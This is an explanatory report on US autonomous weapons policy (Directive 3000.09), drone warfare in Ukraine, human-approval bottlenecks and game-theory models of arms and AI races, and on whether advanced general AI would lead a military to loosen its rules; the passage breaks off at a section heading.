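# Would a military power change its rules on autonomous weapons once it had advanced general AI?

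## What the existing rules require, and what changing them would mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once an operator has activated it. Some defence ministries have issued autonomy directives, which are standing orders on how their forces may develop, approve and use autonomous functions in weapons. The best known is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires the department to build and use such weapons so that people can exercise judgment over the use of force.

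It is unclear whether a rule of this kind would survive the arrival of much more capable AI. An armed force whose machines could do most of the work of its planners, analysts and weapon operators would have new reasons to change the rule, and perhaps some new reasons to keep it. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year as AI develops. The deadline passed in early September, but no revision had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

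### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. How sophisticated the machine is does not enter into it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot, and steer the weapon to its target. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous. So is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives onto its target), early versions of which could pursue a chosen target even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

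An autonomous weapon system selects its targets itself. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, can loiter over an area for up to nine hours. It needs only conventional software to detect a radar emission that matches its onboard library and dive on the source.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset of autonomous weapon systems. They select and engage targets without an operator's approval, but an operator can watch them and stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Outside the Pentagon, people usually describe these distinctions in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, a human "on the loop" can only interrupt, and humans are "out of the loop" when nobody is in a position to interrupt.

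The same aircraft can belong to more than one class. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out its whole mission cycle alone, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which makes the drone, as used, a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive allows this because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to engage. Two provisions limit abuse of this definition. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for purposes of approval, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that requires high-level approval without first obtaining it. Still, a drone like the Altius stays in its class because of an order and a setting, which are easier to change than the aircraft itself.

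Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the phrase "specific target group". The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. It excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A drone that an operator sends out to destroy any tanks it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, even though a person chose the kind of target, the area and the time.

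### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The central standard requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

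These rules do not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the standard as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. Once a commander has assessed the surroundings and decided to send the weapon, it may operate on its own. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A US government paper from 2018 described its meaning as varying with the weapon, the domain of warfare, the operational context and even the function within a single system.

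People have misread the directive from the start. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, a 2013 essay from a group that campaigns for robot arms control, criticised accounts claiming that under the directive a human would always decide when a robot kills, or that it imposed a ten-year moratorium. Senior soldiers made the first mistake too. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by a Washington think tank in 2022, Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed that policy forbade taking the human out of the loop. A four-star general had said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen replies that the directive bans no autonomous weapon and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Some of the defences the colonel was working on did not need the special approval that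 other autonomous weapons need.

Official statements have kept the confusion going. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department ensures a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. The difference matters for any forecast because officers who hold back in the belief that a stricter rule exists could become less restrained simply by learning what the directive says.

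### Tests, reviews, exemptions and the waiver

The directive's firmest requirements concern testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within its scope, however the department buys it, must undergo hardware and software checks, then realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The trials must look for unexpected emergent behaviour and provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or seek the operator's input. If the system is changed after fielding, it must be checked again to confirm that its critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the department can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

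The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. Under its definition of failure, this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which one could always achieve by never engaging a target.

Besides testing, the directive requires senior review, which gives it its reputation for strictness. Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, the officials verify seven conditions, including that the design permits appropriate human judgment, that it minimises the probability and consequences of failures,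 and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially, the review starts again from the beginning.

The procedure does not cover early research, so a laboratory can build and demonstrate a prototype without a review. The first review comes only when a programme is ready to leave the science and technology stage, as Breaking Defense, a trade publication, pointed out when the 2023 text appeared.

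Four categories of weapon need no senior review, although the human-judgment standard, testing and ordinary acquisition approval still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that leave little time to react or that arrive in numbers large enough to swamp the defence (a saturation attack);
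- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets (incoming missiles, drones and boats), not people as such. They apply when a military is defending something of its own and a human would be too slow to approve each shot. An operator must still be able to intervene.

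It is difficult to judge how demanding the senior review is in practice. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to pass it, and took this as proof of how demanding it was. Human Rights Watch, the advocacy organisation, cites a Pentagon spokesperson's statement from 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, and an official who declined in January 2023 to say whether any had done so since. Programme managers may also have avoided the review by keeping their weapons in the semi-autonomous class or in an exempt role. Both explanations are probably true. There is no publicly known case in which the reviewers refused a weapon that a service badly wanted.

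Finally, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review requirements "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the senior officials involved in the reviews asks. The directive does not define urgent need and puts no time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the review section and the paragraph that imposes the reviews, which is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The human-judgment standard and the testing rules are in other parts of the directive and remain in force.

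### What lies outside

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 reissue, told reporters that separate policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown its own armed drones.

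The last item on the list matters most for general AI. A decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not itself fire, is usually not considered a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that this reading no longer fits how wars are fought. Officials still picture the drone or the missile when they apply the definition, while the software directing those weapons increasingly assigns targets and decides when to strike. The paper proposes that the definition cover any agent, in a munition or on a server, that can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, which would widen the rule considerably. Until the department adopts something similar, an AI that drew up the entire target list for a campaign could fall outside the directive altogether, as long as people or separately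 approved weapons carried out the strikes.

### What the 2023 reissue changed and kept

The directive's one substantive revision is the best available evidence of how the department treats its own rule when technology changes. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that usually presses for tighter limits, also found that the overarching policy was unchanged and that "appropriate levels" was still undefined. Comparing the revision with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows where the wording changed.

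| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Crewed bases and platforms, never with humans as targets | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and defence networked from elsewhere; materiel targets only |
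| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets | No separate clause |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A definition that excludes whole classes of target |
| Conditions for senior approval | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| Waiver | Legal review expressly stays in force | No mention of legal review |
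| AI | No separate provisions | The department's AI ethical principles apply |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. A weapon designed to choose new targets when its radio link drops still needs senior review under the 2023 text, even without the old clause, because it has an autonomous mode. The waiver doesn't mention legal review, but this matters less than it seems to because another paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires the military services to have lawyers review their weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that the new text deleted several references to "control" and that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". The second objection is right about the wording, though it is less clear that any test could ever have met the 2012 standard.

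The wider exemptions are a substantive change. In 2012 a supervised autonomous weapon could skip senior review if it protected places or vehicles with people in them. By 2023 it could also skip review if it protected a robot boat. The original exemption was justified because the defenders' lives depended on reacting faster than a human can. A robot boat has nobody aboard, though it is still valuable and still needs a fast defense. Over a decade in which autonomy improved a good deal, the department kept the principle, added paperwork for the hardest cases and widened the exemptions from that paperwork. One revision is weak evidence of a trend, and the officials in charge at the time wanted the United States to look like a responsible leader on military AI.

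### An order that the department can replace

A directive is an instruction within one department. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 one; a successor can sign a third without a vote in Congress. Amending or repealing a statute would take an act of Congress, and a treaty creates obligations to other states. The law of war binds American forces whether or not the directive exists, so a new version could not release them from it.

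The department also generally updates or cancels a directive within ten years. The version first published by the Department of Defense (2012) would have expired in November 2022 if it had not been reissued or certified as current. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave the obligation to update it as one reason for the reissue. Another revision was due by 2033 even if no president had ordered one.

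Congress has so far left the directive's content to the Pentagon but required it to report on changes and use. The department must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver, and report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists writing the directive's requirements into law as an option for Congress. A Senate committee has since proposed this in its draft defence bill of June 2026, which would write both the human-judgment standard and the review process into law, while the House version defers more to the Pentagon (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026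 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Advanced general AI and the four ways a rule can change

In this report, advanced general AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most military planning, analysis and control tasks. The definition does not require consciousness. It also does not require autonomy in the directive's sense, which the Harpy achieved decades ago using a list of radar signals.

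Present systems do part of this work. Anthropic, a US AI company, has stated that the department uses its Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it, though they consider Russia's V2U close. Target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2026 that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. On this evidence, military headquarters are likely to use general AI before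 it is built into munitions, and the directive covers its use in headquarters least.

If a military decides that its rule no longer suits it, or no longer cares whether it does, the rule can stop constraining the military in four ways.

- In a rewrite, the authority issues new text, as the Pentagon did in 2023 when it extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vessels.
- In a reinterpretation, the text stays and people read it differently. Suppose that a commander sends drones against a particular tank formation and the formation scatters before they arrive: officials could decide that each tank, wherever it has gone, still belongs to the "specific target group" the commander selected.
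- In an exception, the rule stands but somebody with authority lifts it for a given case, as when a deputy secretary waives senior review for a weapon that a theatre commander needs next month.
- In disregard, nobody changes or lifts anything, and a unit under fire simply switches a drone into an autonomous mode that no reviewer has approved.

Any of the first three could in principle tighten a rule as well. Adopting the broader definition that Bondar and Mande propose would do so through a rewrite, and officials could achieve part of the same effect by reading the present wording more broadly. The four also differ in how visible they are. American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it rewrites or waives Directive 3000.09, but not when officials begin to read "specific target group" more loosely. A unit that ignores the rule has strong reason to hide it.

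## How speed, numbers and jamming push humans out of the decision

An armed force that wants a person to approve each target loses the seconds that person takes to decide, and it needs a working link between the person and the weapon. These two problems often affect different weapons. A gun on a ship's deck is connected by cable to the operator's console, so the only problem is the delay. A drone a hundred miles behind enemy lines may have an hour to spare but no radio contact.

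### Where the approval sits

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Versions differ, but five steps are enough here: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Detecting a drone needs no human approval, but it takes time. Ukraine's Zvook microphone network detects drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them to a central map within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). If a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h is detected at that range and reported 12 seconds later, it will be overhead about 84 seconds after the report. A jet drone at 500 km/h will be overhead in about 23 seconds. Real defences link many sensors and usually get more warning, but faster drones shorten it in the same proportion.

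Next, a person or a program has to identify the object. Software does this quickly. A person who wants to check needs a picture, which has to come back by radio if the camera is on a distant drone. The decision whether to engage comes next, and a queue forms here if every engagement needs its own approval.

The order to fire must then reach the weapon. This is trivial for a missile still in its launcher, but a munition already in flight needs a working link at that moment, and a drone diving on its target is often low, behind terrain and close to the enemy's jammers. Assessing the result may also require a link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that an attack without one may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations of the law of war harder to verify and easier to deny.

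### Sixty drones in forty seconds

In a hypothetical attack, 60 drones are approaching a base, the defenders have 40 seconds to order shots, and an operator needs 5 seconds to look at each track on the screen and approve an engagement. One operator could approve shots at 8 drones in that time, leaving 52 in the queue. Covering all 60 would take eight operators working in parallel without duplicating each other's work.

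If one approval covers a group of ten, the six decisions take 30 seconds and a single operator is enough. If judging a group takes 10 seconds, one operator can judge only four of the six groups in time, so the base needs two people, still far fewer than eight.

Real attacks are large enough to make this a practical problem. Russia launched 35 missiles and 185 drones at Ukraine overnight on 31 July, according to Ukrainian air force figures in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026). These were spread over a whole night, so few sites would have faced 60 at once. But the attacker chooses the timing and has a strong reason to make the drones arrive together.

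A force can keep human judgment in a fast fight by letting each judgment cover more. Directive 3000.09 already allows this for a "specific target group".

Approving drones in groups makes the operator's judgment coarser. Five seconds for ten drones is half a second each, too little to examine them one by one. The operator can still judge the situation, for example that these ten tracks came in together from the sea and that no friendly aircraft should be there. If each track has a 1% chance of being misidentified, and the errors are independent, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. For all 60, the chance is about 45%.

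As the number of targets in a single approval grows, the approval at some point stops being a judgment about targets, but it is hard to locate that point by counting them. A better test is whether the operator approves specific things already on the screen or only a description that anything might later fit. "Engage those ten" passes this test, but "Engage whatever enters this sector from the north in the next hour" fails because nobody has yet seen what will enter. The second order may still be reasonable, and a person has still decided the place and time. But the machine selects the targets, and under the directive it counts as an autonomous weapon.

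Putting the operator on the loop doesn't solve the problem of numbers either. Sixty engagements in 40 seconds is one every two-thirds of a second, which is too fast for anyone to veto individual shots. The operator can only switch the whole system off, which means accepting the hits.

More capable AI could ease this problem or make it worse. It could group the 60 tracks and show the operator the one that doesn't fit, a slow, climbing track on an airline's usual route. The operator would then spend the whole 40 seconds on the few doubtful cases. But AI could also help an attacker coordinate 600 drones instead of 60.

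### Automatic fire in air defence

Navies accepted this trade-off decades ago. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. The Aegis system on American warships and the land-based Patriot missile battery also have automatic modes. All three closely fit the directive's exemption for supervised defence.

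Patriot also shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard under pressure. In March 2003 a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The British military inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and that the Patriot crew, believing themselves under attack, had fired in self-defence. A human was in the loop, but the crew had neither the time nor the information to catch the system's identification error.

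Ukraine is now moving the same kind of automation into cheap drones. Its forces began using interceptor drones with human pilots in August 2025. By June 2026, AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported the same month that one developer is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, adding "For now." This is almost the same salvo as in the example. If the last step means approving each interception, the battery will need several operators, and its owners will soon want them to approve interceptions in groups.

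### Weapons that finish the attack alone

For attackers, jamming has mattered more than speed. Pilots usually steer small attack drones in Ukraine through the drone's camera. When jamming cuts the picture in the last few hundred metres, the drone usually misses.

The remedy is "last-mile" guidance. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, the software locks on, and the drone completes the dive even if the radio fails. The Decoder, citing a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, reports hit rates of 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it. A unit that used to need eight or nine drones for a target now often needs only one or two, and one company mass-produces a suitable module for $50 to $100. A drone with only this capability is still semi-autonomous, like the Switchblade 600.

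Based on Just Security's account, Operation Spiderweb belongs in the same class. In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups by hand on their screens. Using AI, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal, find and rank targets by camera, and detonate on impact. The hardware could probably have done more than the operators allowed.

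Russia first deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as able to find, select and attack targets on its own. It navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain. Early examples also had a modem that used the mobile phone network. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, wrote that he had just examined a third captured V2U with no modem and therefore no communications channel. He said that jammers have no signal to disrupt in such a drone, and that V2Us had already attacked crowds at markets. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes him in its account of a V2U strike on an industrial district of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026. Without a link, an operator can't choose the target after launch or recall the drone.

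But the lack of a data link between operator and drone doesn't prove that the machine chose the target. In the most famous early case, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without such a link. Some analysts concluded that it was the first autonomous weapon to attack people. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. An operator could have locked the drone onto a truck before the connection ended, and the public evidence doesn't show whether one did.

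### How common machine target selection had become by late 2026

Until this year, the cautious view was that humans were hardly ever pushed out of the decision. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her contacts in the Ukrainian military thought they were very far from "real killer robots". In April 2026, The Decoder still cited CSIS for the view that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets by itself.

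Several reports since then have made that view outdated. The weakest comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that around the middle of 2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed this, and its official position is that it fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy also has some interest in the story because he builds drones.

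Better evidence comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who spoke to the New York Times in July 2026, just after losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister. In the interview, reposted as *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he described a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. In May, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes had said that Ukraine could send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless an operator still confirms the Hornet's targets over a link, which is possible under the analyst's description.

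In the best-documented case, a small Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which were transmitting.

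As in Libya, the lack of an antenna proves little, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point and gives more weight to what was in the computer. The Nvidia module was unencrypted, and the investigators say it contained terrain images and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of modules that reporters had photographed in two other drones. The claims about the code come only from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a side in the war, but they are specific and fit the hardware.

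How the Pentagon would classify this drone is less clear than the headlines suggest. A lawyer could argue that it is semi-autonomous, because an operator chose the petrol station as the target and the machine chose only which part of it to hit. That argument would be much harder to make for a V2U patrolling a road for any truck. The three deaths came from bad flying near a target that no human should have picked, and an approval at the last second would not have corrected the choice of target.

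Nobody has published a count of such attacks, so only rough bounds are available. Drones account for more than 95% of strikes on the battlefield, according to Fedorov (Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features of any kind, about 0.5% of the two million it made. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that machine vision had so far worked at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. But Beskrestnov said in early July that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya en masse in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко (2026), *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska (2026)) reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, though autonomous guidance can mean navigation alone.

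Both armies now appear to use machine target selection in a small but rising share of real attacks. The analyst Rob Lee says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that the technology still makes a significant number of recognition errors. Russia nonetheless plans to put AI into more of its long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles next year.

### Delay as a risk to be justified

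The United States is not fighting under these conditions at home, but drones keep appearing over its bases. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

This shifts the burden of proof to officials who refuse a request, who must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When testing indicates low or manageable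 risk, officials are to grant interim approvals before the paperwork is finished. ExecutiveGov sets out these terms. A corrected version dated 5 November mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. Officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

All of this concerns months of administrative work on radio frequencies, network connections, and safety and legal reviews, not the seconds before a shot. According to the department's own announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum leaves existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone systems unchanged. Those policies already give commanders on the ground considerable discretion under December 2025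 guidance, which is summarised in the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. So it would be wrong to cite the memorandum as permission for automatic fire.

The memorandum may still matter for the autonomy rules. A supervised weapon that defends a crewed base against a drone swarm already skips senior review, so the checks that the memorandum speeds up are much of the scrutiny left before the weapon is fielded. An official who doubts the software must now defend that doubt in writing against a deadline, while a colleague who approves it does not have to record the risk of a mistaken shot. The same reasoning could also spread to decisions to fire. If somebody must justify the risk of delay in approving a weapon, an officer may well argue that delay in approving a shot needs justifying too.

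### Decisions that nobody has to make in seconds

The attackers had plenty of time in all three cases. Russian operators picked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, with its fixed propane tanks, before launch. Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing Spiderweb. A Hornet flying 100 miles spends a long time in the air before it reaches a truck. The attackers turned to software because the radio might fail, because software guides a drone more accurately than stored coordinates do, or because pilots have become prime targets themselves.

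A commander whose drone loses its link has more options than a ship's crew facing a missile salvo. Some drones in Ukraine use a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits their range. A commander can also limit the drone's search to twenty minutes and a stretch of road that civilians have left. Or the drone can abandon its attack when the link drops, much as Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits. Abandoning the attack means losing a drone and missing a truck, whereas a ship that holds its fire may sink. The case for automatic fire in defence therefore doesn't justify it in attack, even when the software is the same.

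Some attacks do have to be quick, because a missile launcher may stay in the open for only a few minutes and a moving vehicle can change position in the second or two a video signal takes to arrive. An army losing people every day will also find it hard to keep a rule of "just give up" when the alternative multiplies its hit rate by four or more. But one Ukrainian expert told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. For that reason, he expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

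The argument from speed is even weaker for decisions made further from the weapon. Staff officers take hours or days to decide whether to open an offensive, which bridges to destroy and how many civilian deaths a target could justify. Even after a warning of nuclear attack, leaders have minutes to decide how to respond.

Advanced general AI could change this by speeding up everything around the human decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI planner proposes 600 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to examine each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, or thirteen officers on eight-hour shifts. The officers would then be the slow step in the headquarters, as the operator was in the salvo. But the headquarters created this queue itself, and it could add reviewers or strike fewer targets without losing anything in the next 40 seconds. Commanders will find that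 harder to accept if they believe the enemy's planners are not waiting for human review.

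## How a rival's choices weaken a rule, and how a lead can protect it

A commander who suspects that the enemy's staff has stopped waiting for human review has a reason to stop waiting too, and the enemy's commander may suspect the same of him. Both can end up fighting without human judgment even if neither wanted to. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Once a war begins, a military can drop a restraint within hours, as the US Navy did with its limits on submarine warfare in December 1941.

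### Two powers, one choice

Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to keep or drop human approval of targets. The table gives A's result and then B's, in invented numbers where higher is better.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops approval | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both powers do best if both keep approval, because there are fewer accidents and wrongful deaths. A power that keeps it alone does worst, because its slower force may lose. If A is sure of B's choice, A should make the same one, whether that is keeping approval (4 against 3) or dropping it (2 against 0).

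A usually isn't sure whether B will keep approval. If p is the probability that B keeps it, keeping it gives A an average of 4p, and dropping it gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping it is better only when p is above two-thirds. So a power that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will still drop approval if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has already dropped it.

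If the payoff for being the only side to drop approval rises from 3 to, say, 5, A and B each do better by dropping it whatever the other does. Both then end up with 2 when they could have had 4, which is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out a matrix of this kind for the race to artificial general intelligence, then reject it as a guide to policy. They argue that it understates the dangers of racing, and that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race.

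Reliable inspection would solve the first version of the game, since neither side would have a reason to drop approval if it could see that the other was keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection isn't enough by itself, but it lets each side make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose that a cheater gets 5 a year until its rival finds out, and 2 a year from then on because the rival drops approval as well. If both expect an 80% chance each year that the rivalry will continue for another, each does better by staying honest if cheating would be discovered within four years, but not if discovery would take five. This is optimistic, because a hidden autonomous mode would probably bring most of its advantage in the first days of a war, when the threat of later retaliation is a weak deterrent.

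Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to verify that a drone like the Altius needs human approval to attack, since a technician could load a different program the day after they leave. Opening the code to inspection would also help the enemy find ways to jam or deceive the weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which would make each side's guesses about the other less accurate. AI that can analyse very large programs might make inspection easier if both sides trusted it, but it couldn't stop a technician from changing the program afterwards.

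### The race to the precipice

In the game, the two powers are equals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out what happens when one side is ahead. They modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the model also fits other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

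When all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can expect 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, if it accepts defeat. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.5, it wins and can expect almost 0.5, so it cuts, and the leader has to cut in turn. This stops only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2, because the runner-up would then have to go just below 0.1 to win, and it can expect 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, by losing.

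In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 instead of 0.1 can keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.2, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it doesn't have to cut safety at all.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all possible gaps. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, it is 67%. With five teams, it rises to 83%, because the top two are then usually closer together. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it from 67% to 42%.

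### What a lead can pay for

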